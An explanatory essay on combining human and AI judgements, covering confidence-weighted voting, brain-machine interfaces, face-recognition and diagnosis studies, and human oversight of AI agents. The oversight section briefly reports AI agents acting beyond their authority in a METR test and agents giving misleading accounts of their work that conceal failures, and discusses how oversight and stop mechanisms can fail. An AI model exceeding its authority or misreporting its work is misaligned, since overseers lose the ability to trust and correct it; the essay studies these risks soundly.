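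The relief team's decision depended on the weighting rule. Its program weighted each vote by how far the voter's confidence exceeded 0.5 and sent the crew to the city. Log-odds weights would have given the same result, by 3.89 to 1.62, but adding up the raw confidence values would have sent the crew to the valley, by 2.4 to 2.3.

Log-odds weights depend heavily on accurate confidence figures, because the weights grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%. One member at 99.9% outvotes seventeen at 60%. If the member who said yes at 90% is really right only 60% of the time, the chance that yes is correct falls from 80% to 40%, but the program still chooses yes. Capping the weights could limit the damage.

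The starting odds also matter. If the right answer is yes in only a quarter of cases, the same three votes make yes 57% likely instead of 80%.

The hardest condition to meet is that members' errors are independent. If five people who are each right 72% of the time all give the same answer, and their errors are independent, that answer is more than 99% likely to be right. If they all make the same mistakes, it is only 72% likely to be right, and adding members whose errors are correlated in this way doesn't improve it.

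People who can talk to each other already come close to the log-odds rule. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) tested seven groups of three. Each member saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. After discussing their answers, the groups decided as accurately as the log-odds rule and more accurately than a simple majority. However, they gave members' judgments more equal weight than the rule does and were less confident in the result. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* models real groups by multiplying the summed log-odds by a fitted factor, and a factor below one would describe this lower confidence.

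A collaborative BMI is therefore most likely to be useful when a group has no time to talk.

### Ten people, one network and 288 crowds

In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) added a machine to the vote. Ten participants wearing EEG caps looked at 288 images of people walking indoors. Before each block of 48 images, they memorised a target face. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants then pressed a button to say whether it had contained the target. A quarter of the images did.

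A neural network did the same task. It found the faces in each image, turned each face into a list of 128 numbers and measured how far that list was from the target's. If the closest face was within a cut-off distance, the network answered "present". Its confidence depended on how far that face's distance was from the cut-off.

The percentages that Valeriani and Poli report work out at roughly these numbers of images:

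| | Targets found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 216 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 41 (56.9%) | 49 | 72.3% |
| Network | 30 (41.7%) | 3 | 84.4% |
| Always answering "absent" | 0 | 0 | 75% |

The network was more accurate than eight of the ten people because it almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed more targets than the average person.

Valeriani and Poli then compared five ways of combining the answers.

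| Who votes | How the group decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Simple majority | Least accurate at every group size |
| People only | Each vote weighted by decoded confidence | Better than a simple majority at every size tested |
| People and the network | Simple majority, with one vote for the network | Better than weighted people in groups with two to six people, worse with eight or nine |
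| People and the network | Every vote weighted, including the network's | Most accurate with three or more people; level with the previous method with two |
| Pairs of one person and the network | The more confident member of each pair decides, then the pairs vote by simple majority | Less accurate than giving the network one weighted vote |

The fourth method, which treats the network as one more weighted member, worked best. In the fifth, every pair includes the network. If the network misses a face with high confidence, it can change several pairs' votes at once, which creates correlated errors. With this method, larger groups found fewer targets than smaller ones.

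Groups made up only of people never became as accurate as the network alone, however large they were. According to Valeriani's article in The Conversation, at least five people had to be combined with the network to do significantly better than either people or the network alone. That improvement requires a lot of staff and EEG equipment, while the network is a free program.

The participants also tended to make the same mistakes. More than half of them missed the target in 39% of the images that contained it (about 28 of 72). Adding people therefore did little to help a group find more targets, and the share found levelled off near the average person's. The improvement in accuracy must have come mostly from fewer false alarms. A group that found 41 of the 72 targets and raised no false alarms would be right in 89% of images, about five percentage points better than the network. To improve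 further, it would have to find more targets.

### Two target faces and 1,013 groups

Each person worked alone, and Valeriani and Poli later used the recordings to assemble every possible group of two to ten people, 1,013 in all. All of these groups come from the same ten people. The 252 groups of five, for example, overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 252 separate groups would. The statistical tests don't account for this overlap, and some of their p-values are below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A different ten people might have produced a noticeably different result.

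The images also repeated the same people and moments. There were only two target people, and three cameras recorded each moment from different angles, so the 72 images with a target show only 24 moments. A network that happened to be bad at recognizing one of the two faces would score poorly on half of the test.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because always answering "absent" would have scored 75%, more than the average person. Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. Police looking for a dangerous suspect might accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while an innocent passenger would prefer fewer false alarms.

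In a real airport, the target would be extremely rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 contained the target and the error rates stayed the same. In 100,000 images, the network would find about four of the ten targets and raise roughly 1,400 false alarms. The average person would find about six and raise more than 22,000.

The time limit put the people at a disadvantage. A security officer who isn't sure about a face can look again or replay the video, which would probably improve accuracy. The experiment resembles a quick glance at a live feed more than a careful search.

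The voting rule also ignored useful information. The network's "present" answers were right 30 times out of 33, while the average person's were wrong more often than right. A program that weighted each member's "present" and "absent" answers differently could use this information.

The confidence weights were not very informative either. The median decoded confidence was 0.850 when people were right and 0.747 when they were wrong, so a typical right answer counted only 14% more than a typical wrong one. With log-odds weights, it would have counted 60% more. The network's weight came from a different formula, which converts a distance into a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't estimate a probability. Its weights were usually slightly lower than those of the people, so a person's answer would often prevail when the two disagreed. Valeriani and Poli suggest that this may make such a group more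 acceptable to its human members. But the people's advantage results from how the two scales were set up, and the network was more accurate than most of the people who would overrule it.

### What a better network does to the case for people

Face-recognition networks have improved since 2019, which makes it harder for people to add anything. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested how close in ability a person and a machine have to be for the combination to help, in *Unlocking the power of partnership*. Seventy-three people, including 27 forensic face examiners, had rated how sure they were that each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers averaged each person's ratings with a network's.

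The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The network scored 0.947. People who scored up to 0.092 lower could still improve the result because they made different mistakes, but most people further behind made it worse. When the researchers combined the network with each person, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the network alone.

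Phillips and colleagues chose the limit of 0.092 because it worked best on the same data, and a second test with another network gave 0.188, so the limit is not a general constant. The two networks date from 2015 and 2017, which makes the study better evidence for the general rule than for how people compare with systems in 2026. Phillips and colleagues also note that machines now often perform at or near the top of the human range, even at telling identical twins apart. As the machine improves, fewer people are close enough to it in performance to help, and they have fewer mistakes left to correct.

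The log-odds rule shows roughly how quickly this happens. Suppose people are right 72.3% of the time, as in the 2019 experiment, and all errors are independent. If the network is right 84.4% of the time, two people who agree should overrule it. If it is right 99% of the time, overruling it takes five people, and at 99.9% it takes eight. If errors were correlated, it would take more people.

However, a high benchmark score doesn't show that a network has reached this point. The network in the cyborg study had scored 99.38% on a standard face-recognition benchmark, yet it found only 41.7% of the targets in the crowd images. Finding out whether people still improve a newer system would require testing the people and the system on the cameras and crowds they will work with.

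### When decoded confidence beats self-report

A decoder should do better than a person's own report, because some people are habitually overconfident and people use rating scales differently. The decoder learns from each person's record of right and wrong answers, which can correct for these habits. It also saves time. Participants in the Essex studies had up to four seconds to report their confidence, much longer than most of them took to decide.

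But self-reports could also be adjusted to each person's record. In the 2017 study, Valeriani and colleagues tried some simple ways of rescaling them and found no significant improvement. The comparison in the 2021 study is fairer because a trained model turned people's reported confidence and response times into a probability of being right. Adding EEG to this model made groups of two to eight more accurate in the corridor task, and most groups of those sizes more accurate in the outpost task. The brain signals therefore contained some information that the other two measures lacked.

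The best system in that study used all three measures, so people's reported confidence was worth including. Response time alone also did better than a simple majority. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using it when EEG equipment isn't available. It is slightly less accurate, but would be the sensible choice for many teams.

Decoded confidence has a more basic limit when nobody knows the right answer. A decoder has to be trained on past decisions that researchers can mark as right or wrong, and marking them is easy with polar bears but much harder with disaster relief. The relief team may never learn what would have happened if it had sent the crew to the valley. The team could train the decoder on practice problems, but the decoder's confidence estimates might not carry over to a decision that depends on a hospital generator. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that collaborative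 BMIs have mostly dealt with two options and urgent decisions about things people see or hear. They also expect the EEG method to be unusable during strenuous exercise or intense mental fatigue, which are both likely in relief work.

### If members could see one another's answers

In a real team, people would usually know what their colleagues and the machine thought. The 2017 study tested a limited version of this with seven pairs of people. After each person had answered the polar bear question and reported their confidence, they saw their partner's answer and confidence for two seconds and could change their mind.

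The pairs' first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for people who had worked alone on the same task. Always answering "no bear" would have been wrong only 25% of the time, because a bear appeared in a quarter of the images. The pairs gave these first answers before seeing what their partner thought of that image, so they cannot simply have been copying. They were different people from those who worked alone and had a longer session, which might explain some of the gap. But people working alone improved with practice, while the pairs got worse. The pairs may have trusted their quick impressions less because they knew a partner would see their answers.

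Seeing the partner's answer didn't help either. The pairs resolved their disagreements no better than chance. Their reported confidence also became a poor guide to whether they were right, whereas decoded confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is the best argument in these studies for reading confidence from the brain, though it comes from only 14 people.

Discussion worked well in the study by Meyen and colleagues, probably because participants had different evidence and could explain it. The two people in each Essex pair saw the same image and could exchange only a yes or no and a number. The relief team is more like Meyen's groups, since only the doctor knows about the generator.

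Showing people the machine's answer would create a further problem, because the group could count one opinion several times. Suppose the network outputs "absent" with 84.4% confidence, and five people who have no idea adopt both its answer and its confidence. Their decoders might correctly detect that they now feel sure, but not where that confidence came from. The log-odds rule would then treat the six copies of one opinion as independent evidence and put the odds of "absent" at about 25,000 to 1, when they are about 5 to 1.

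The earlier precaution of recording everyone's judgement before they see the others' would avoid this. If the team then talked and voted again, the program would need new weights for the second vote, because the members' judgements would no longer be independent. The decoders might also need retraining. In the 2017 study, EEG shortly after the button press differed between right and wrong answers in people working alone, but not in pairs that communicated.

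## Whether people still add common sense and judgement

The usual argument for keeping people in a human-AI collective is that people have common sense and AI does not. Cui and Yasseri (2024), for example, wrote that AI lacks people's deep understanding of objects and experiences, misses contextual and cultural meanings in language, and cannot make ethical decisions because it has no intentionality, care or responsibility. A version of this claim that experiments could test is that adding people to a group of AI agents improves its decisions, because the people supply something the agents lack.

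"Common sense" can refer to at least four such things:

- everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave
- recognition that a situation is outside the usual range
- local facts that nobody gave the machine
- a say in what the goal should be

AI progress affects each of them differently, so the claim can fail for one and still hold for another.

### Everyday knowledge

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots early that year whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

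*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a more careful test of seven models, with 18 prompts covering this question and two similar ones. Six of the models together answered only 9 of their 108 prompts correctly, while the seventh answered 16 of 18. In all seven, the need to bring the car shifted the answers away from walking by roughly the same amount at every distance. That need was treated as one factor to balance against the short distance, when it should have ruled out walking.

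In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5%. Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem but did the task anyway in another 13.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in another 21.7%, so each identified the problem about two-thirds of the time. Models that had gone along with the premise could often supply the relevant knowledge when asked again without the distracting task. Adding a short instruction also closed much of the gap.

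These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made a model fail. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while o1-preview scored 41.7% in an early round and Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%.

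Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6% by 8 September 2026, although Tabbit, a browser company, says it could not recheck the original page. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, so the human average could easily be off by five points in either direction, and the best models and the people are level on these figures.

Common sense is also hard to score. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats it as agreement with what one's community believes, and notes that auditors who relabelled some benchmarks disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers.

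Everyday knowledge therefore no longer gives people a dependable advantage over the best systems, though models still occasionally make mistakes that few adults would. If telling a model to check the premise prevents many of these mistakes, they are a weak reason to add a person, because a second AI agent could do the checking.

### Recognising the unusual

Hemmatian and colleagues describe AI as brittle when it encounters "unknown unknowns" and liable to fail with high confidence and without warning. They describe people as good at detecting anomalies.

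AI systems have become much better at handling unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which beat the benchmark's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% for its standard set-up, and 99.9% with features OpenAI designed for managing context.

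But players of these games know that every level is new, while a relief worker may have to notice that a situation only looks familiar. Suppose a satellite image shows an intact bridge, but no lorry has crossed it all morning. An agent that judges bridges from satellite images could be very confident and wrong, while a driver might sense that something was odd before she could explain it.

Professional work requires some of this alertness. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives AI agents 50 tax assignments, spread over 1,789 files, in which they must identify issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. A pass requires meeting 95% of the marking criteria, so an agent could spot every overlooked issue and still fail on other criteria. The agents are unreliable at this standard, but without scores for human tax advisers, we can't tell whether people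 would do better.

People's ability to recognise the unusual is a better reason to include them than their everyday knowledge, but they may not do it reliably. Hemmatian and colleagues also describe human attention as narrow and easily tired, and in the cyborg-groups experiment most participants missed the target in the same images.

### Facts that nobody gave the machine

For example, a more intelligent agent could not use satellite images and fuel tables to work out the doctor's news about the hospital generator. It might ask, which would be valuable, but somebody would still have to answer.

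Better access to information would let agents replace this contribution, but better reasoning alone would not. If the generator sent fault alerts over a network, the agent tracking fuel could receive them before the doctor learned of the problem. People will keep this advantage longest where the facts come from private conversations, damaged places without working sensors, or records that an agent has no permission to read.

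This advantage is also limited to people who have the local information. A second doctor who had not spoken to the hospital would add nothing on this point, however good her judgement. A collective that needs local facts should therefore look for people in different places with different contacts, and give them a way to report what they know.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Sending the repair crew to the city might save more lives this week, while sending it to the valley might prevent hunger next year. An AI agent may predict both outcomes better than anyone on the team, but its predictions don't determine how to weigh lives saved now against hunger prevented later.

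People can be entitled to make such a choice without being better informed. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about the likely results, because it is the patient's body. Likewise, the people of the city and the valley have a claim to be heard because they will live with the outcome. This argument is firmer than Cui and Yasseri's, which relies on intentionality and care and would weaken if a future AI system had those qualities.

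The argument doesn't give the relief team's four members a special right to choose, since they may live in neither place. They would need authority from the people affected or from a government that represents them. An AI agent could probably predict what most residents would say, especially if common sense means agreement with one's community, but its prediction wouldn't count as their vote.

Weighting votes by accuracy is the wrong method for choosing the goal. As the agents became more accurate, their weights would grow and people would have less say in the goal, even if nobody intended it. The team could avoid this by separating predictions from preferences. The program could use accuracy weights to estimate the likely result of each option, but it should leave the choice between those results to people with the authority to make it.

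### How a weaker partner can help or harm

Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. It requires that they make mistakes on different cases, and that whoever combines their answers can tell which answer to trust when they disagree.

Suppose an AI agent is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor in 60. If their errors are independent, the cases divide like this:

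| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 48 | 32 |
| **AI wrong** | 12 | 8 |

The doctor sees the agent's answer and has the final say. When they disagree, she overrules the agent in three-quarters of the cases where she is right and a quarter of those where she is wrong. She therefore corrects 9 of the 12 mistakes she disagreed with, and overturns 8 of the 32 right answers she disagreed with. Together they get 81 right, one more than the agent alone.

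Now suppose that the agent and the doctor are just as accurate as before, but find the same cases difficult:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 56 | 24 |
| **AI wrong** | 4 | 16 |

She is as good as before at judging when to overrule the agent, but now she corrects 3 mistakes and spoils 6 right answers. The total falls to 77, so the team would do better without her.

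Poor judgement about whom to trust does even more damage. If she overruled the agent in half of all disagreements in the first table's cases, whether or not she was right, she would correct 6 of its mistakes and overturn 16 of its right answers. The pair would get 70 right, halfway between her score and the agent's.

### What experiments on pairs have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the evidence. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. It reports 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

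On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23. The second result depended on which partner was better. Combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when it was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. One study in their collection used the same design for several tasks. In the two tasks below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

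| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the 2024 analysis, telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. The researchers compared each human-AI combination with whichever partner had scored higher, which is a slightly too demanding test because a partner may score higher partly by luck.

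Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built AI agents that search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and update the results. In the October 2026 version, which covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, but fewer than one in ten comparisons included results for the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the pipeline may contain errors they have not found. Still, the results show the same pattern as the earlier experiments, and almost all of the studies are new.

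Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Doctors and language models that answered separately

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The study used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

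A program matched different names for the same disease and scored each diagnosis. A first choice earned one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the model's or physician's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the group's list.

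Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians and models saw the same information, so the benefit came from their making different mistakes, not from physicians knowing local facts. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so another model was less useful than a physician for adding different mistakes.

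This result and the meta-analysis mostly concern different ways of combining answers, so they conflict less than they seem to. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Zöller and colleagues collected separate answers and combined them by a fixed rule, so no physician could give up a correct diagnosis after seeing a model's wrong one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians revised their diagnoses after seeing AI advice. Individual physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial mistakes, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

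The number of possible answers also matters. In a choice between city and valley, a person and an AI who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses will often differ, while right ones match and their points add up. The physicians were also similar in ability to the models. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, compared with 46% to 66% for the models.

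The benefit may be smaller in a hospital in late 2026. It was smallest for the best model, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes to correct. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over common, straightforward ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

### Variety that groups of AI agents lose

People may also help by searching in different places. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty (how far a creative product departs from earlier ones) from diversity (how much the products in a set differ from one another). AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity. In one study the paper reviews, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT, 94% shared concepts with others, and nine people independently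 chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a group's success. They recruited 503 people for a game in which players guessed a hidden word and learned how close each guess was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round's player saw the best guess so far. In mixed games, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent.

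| Group | Average best score per round |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Human-only groups also scored lower than mixed groups overall, but caught up by the last two rounds. The Gemini-only groups stayed near the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. In a typical game, only 37% of their guesses were distinct words, compared with 58% in mixed games and 86% when one person played all ten rounds.

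Agents did much better in mixed groups than in agent-only groups, while people did about as well as in groups of people. The people's varied guesses gave the agents better places to search. Adding a second AI model improved Gemini-only groups about a third as much as adding people did, so some of the benefit came simply from having different kinds of player. The agents had only a simple prompt for each guess, and a newer model with instructions to search more widely might close more of the gap.

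In an earlier experiment, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 879 people and GPT-4o agents rewrite one another's stories over 25 rounds (*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*). AI-only groups started with the most varied stories, but their variety fell while that of mixed groups rose and ended higher. Readers still rated the AI-only stories as the most creative, at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for mixed groups.

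These studies support including people more for the different ideas they propose than for any superior judgement. In a series of programming experiments that Youngblood and colleagues review, an AI could replace the human who chose between versions without making the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. People may lose the advantage of proposing different ideas if they all consult the same model first.

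### What a brain signal could add to a keyboard

People can already type most of what they contribute. The doctor can type that the generator is failing and which outcome she prefers. An electrode cap could at most detect a leaning towards one option, which is not yet a decision.

A BMI might be more useful for deciding whom to trust. In the first of the doctor's two tables, a perfect signal of who was right in each disagreement would raise the pair's score from 81 to 92. In the second, where their mistakes overlap, it could raise the score only to 84, because both are wrong in 16 cases and knowing whom to trust would not correct those.

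People can report their confidence without a brain link. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians judged 100 scans and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. A program combined their ratings with the AI's probability, weighting the AI at 70% for junior clinicians and 50% for senior ones. Senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the AI. The AI alone averaged 97%, but across several datasets, so we can't tell from these figures whether the combination beat it on the same scans.

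A BMI would have to improve on such ratings, and the Essex experiments suggest it sometimes could for quick visual judgements. The most promising use would be to detect a brain signal that appears when something looks wrong to a person who has not yet put it into words. The team's program could then prompt her to look again. It should not count the signal as a vote, since she might be reacting to a loud noise or an unpleasant picture. Researchers would need to compare this with a button marked "something is off", which is cheaper and lets her decide when to raise the alarm.

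### The human share as AI improves

When both partners answer the same question, a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct, as with face recognition. The table assumes that the doctor is still right in 60% of cases and that her errors are independent of the AI's. The last column covers only cases where they disagree, and shows how many times as likely she must be to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

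| AI's accuracy alone | Cases in 100 that only she gets right | Times as likely to overrule a wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | More than 2.7 |
| 95% | 3 | More than 12.7 |
| 99% | 0.6 | More than 66 |

At 99%, she would need to know almost perfectly when she was wrong, which is unlikely for someone who is wrong 40% of the time. Letting her decide every case would almost certainly make the results worse.

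An AI that is right 99% of the time on average can still be right only half the time on a rare kind of case, such as roads after a type of flood that its training data did not include. A person could help a great deal with such cases if someone or something recognised them soon enough to ask her. The team would have to test her on rare cases, because her accuracy on ordinary ones would be a poor guide to whether she could help.

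As the agents improved, the relief team could sensibly give them most of the forecasting. The doctor would spend less time voting on which roads were open and more time reporting what the hospitals had told her. The agents could estimate how many people each plan would save and feed, but the people affected, or their representatives, would still choose between those outcomes.

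## Whether people in the loop protect against AI error and loss of control

Even if the relief team leaves most of the forecasting to its AI agents, someone may still have to catch an agent's mistake or stop an agent from doing something unauthorised. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a large group of agents had acted beyond their authority during a test. Protection against such failures is the other main reason for keeping people in a human-AI collective, but a person who approves every order can provide it only if she can tell bad orders from good ones.

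### What an overseer needs

In the relief example, the repair crew moves only after the team leader approves the order. For her approval to protect anyone, she has to be able to:

- notice that something is wrong
- understand the plan well enough to judge it
- act before the harm happens
- form her own view, independently of the agent
- stop the agent by a route that the agent doesn't control

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies now build agents in ways that make most of the needs of human oversight harder to meet. A brain-machine interface would help with some of these needs but not others.

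People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". Better agents can make this worse. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". If the route-planning agent is right 99 times in 100, the leader may approve good orders all morning before a bad one arrives. A BMI might help through the look-again prompt suggested earlier or by detecting that her attention has drifted.

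The interface would do little to help the leader understand what the agents are doing. An agent produces a long record of reasoning, tool use and messages to other agents, faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and by assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, including reports that conceal failures. The leader still has to read and think about all this at the usual human pace, and a write channel that delivers only prearranged codes can't be used to explain a plan to her.

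A BMI would not give her much more time either. Suppose the agents draft 60 orders an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, so she can check only 20. An implant that saved half a second on the key press for each order she checks would save her ten seconds an hour. The pseudonymous writer niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that a link which doubles a supervisor's speed loses its advantage as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast. A rule that makes the agents wait for her approval would help her more. Because waiting slows the work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring approval only for consequential actions and presenting related actions together.

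To be independent, the leader needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and she shouldn't benefit from approving its work. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before making their own, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their view first. They also recommend that nobody oversee an output they stand to gain from. A read channel doesn't threaten her independence by itself, but if an agent interprets the decoder's output, as in some of the assistive designs discussed earlier, her objection to the agent reaches other people in the agent's words.

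Stopping an agent is hardest for a person who has no other way to act. In Neuralink's prototype, a Grok-based agent takes control of the computer's operating system once the user gives it a task, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The same report includes an early result from one participant in the speech trial, who reached 75 words per minute with an error rate of 5.8%. If errors were independent, about 45% of ten-word instructions would contain at least one. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has published no figures for how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably it works with Grok. A user who saw the agent misunderstand an instruction might have to send the correction through the same computer the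 agent was controlling.

A decoder that constantly checks for the thought "stop" would also raise false alarms. If it checks once a second and gives a false alarm one time in a thousand, it will wrongly halt the agent three or four times an hour. Requiring several matching readings in a row would prevent most false stops but delay the real ones. A switch that cuts off the agent's access is quicker and more reliable for anyone who can move a finger.

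The evidence that oversight itself wears people down is less settled than the evidence that they overlook machine errors. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports, and Mitchell and colleagues call some of it early or initial. For example, they cite EEG evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain areas, but this doesn't establish that those people would be worse at checking an agent. Sceptics expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise as the plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show how far people's skills will decline.

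### How one wrong cue defeats a majority

If one overseer is unreliable, a team might appoint five and follow the majority. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five mediocre judges therefore make a fairly good panel, at 84%.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Suppose all five judges get advice from the same machine, and this bias leads them all to follow it in half of the cases where it is wrong. In the other half, they judge for themselves as before. The group would then be right in none of the first half and 84% of the second, or 42% of these cases overall. Adding judges would barely help. Nine would be right in 45% of the cases, and no number of them could exceed 50%, because everyone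 is wrong together in half the cases.

The result is even worse if the judges give in to the machine separately, each in a different half of the cases. Each judge is then right in only 35% of the cases where the machine errs.

| How five judges treat a wrong cue | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 70% | 84% |
| All five follow it in the same half of cases | 35% | 42% |
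| Each follows it in half of cases, independently of the others | 35% | 24% |

The last row is so low because a majority vote amplifies whatever most members tend to do. When most of them tend to be wrong, a larger group is wrong more often.

These figures cover only cases where the machine was wrong. If the machine is usually right, a panel that follows it will score very well in everyday use, but those scores won't show how the panel performs when the machine fails.

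### Drones, wrong cues and brain signals

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested whether brain signals could help a group in this position. Two of the researchers, Riccardo Poli and Caterina Cinel, had worked on the earlier Essex studies. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the 2025 study.

Seventeen people wore EEG caps and virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As each object on the ground came into sight, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI had classified the object as a target and blue if it had not. The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect and that they should make their own decisions. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person did 300 trials, half of them in simulated darkness to make the task harder.

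For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on EEG from around the moment the marker appeared, to predict whether the person's answer would be correct. They then used the recordings to simulate every possible team of two, four, six and eight. One method took a simple majority of the button presses. The "neuro-decoupled" method replaced each button press with the decoder's output, weighted by the decoder's confidence. A mixed method gave equal weight to the button presses and the decoder's output.

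The table shows the results for eight-person teams in the dark. The published accuracies imply that the AI was wrong in about 17% of these trials, or roughly 26 of each person's 150. The two figures marked "about" come from the same calculation.

| How the team decided | All trials | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 89.4% | 99.0% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by reported confidence | 91.1% | about 99% | 54.4% |
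| Brain signals only | 91.4% | about 96% | 68.3% |
| Reported confidence and brain signals | 93.3% | 99.6% | 63.2% |

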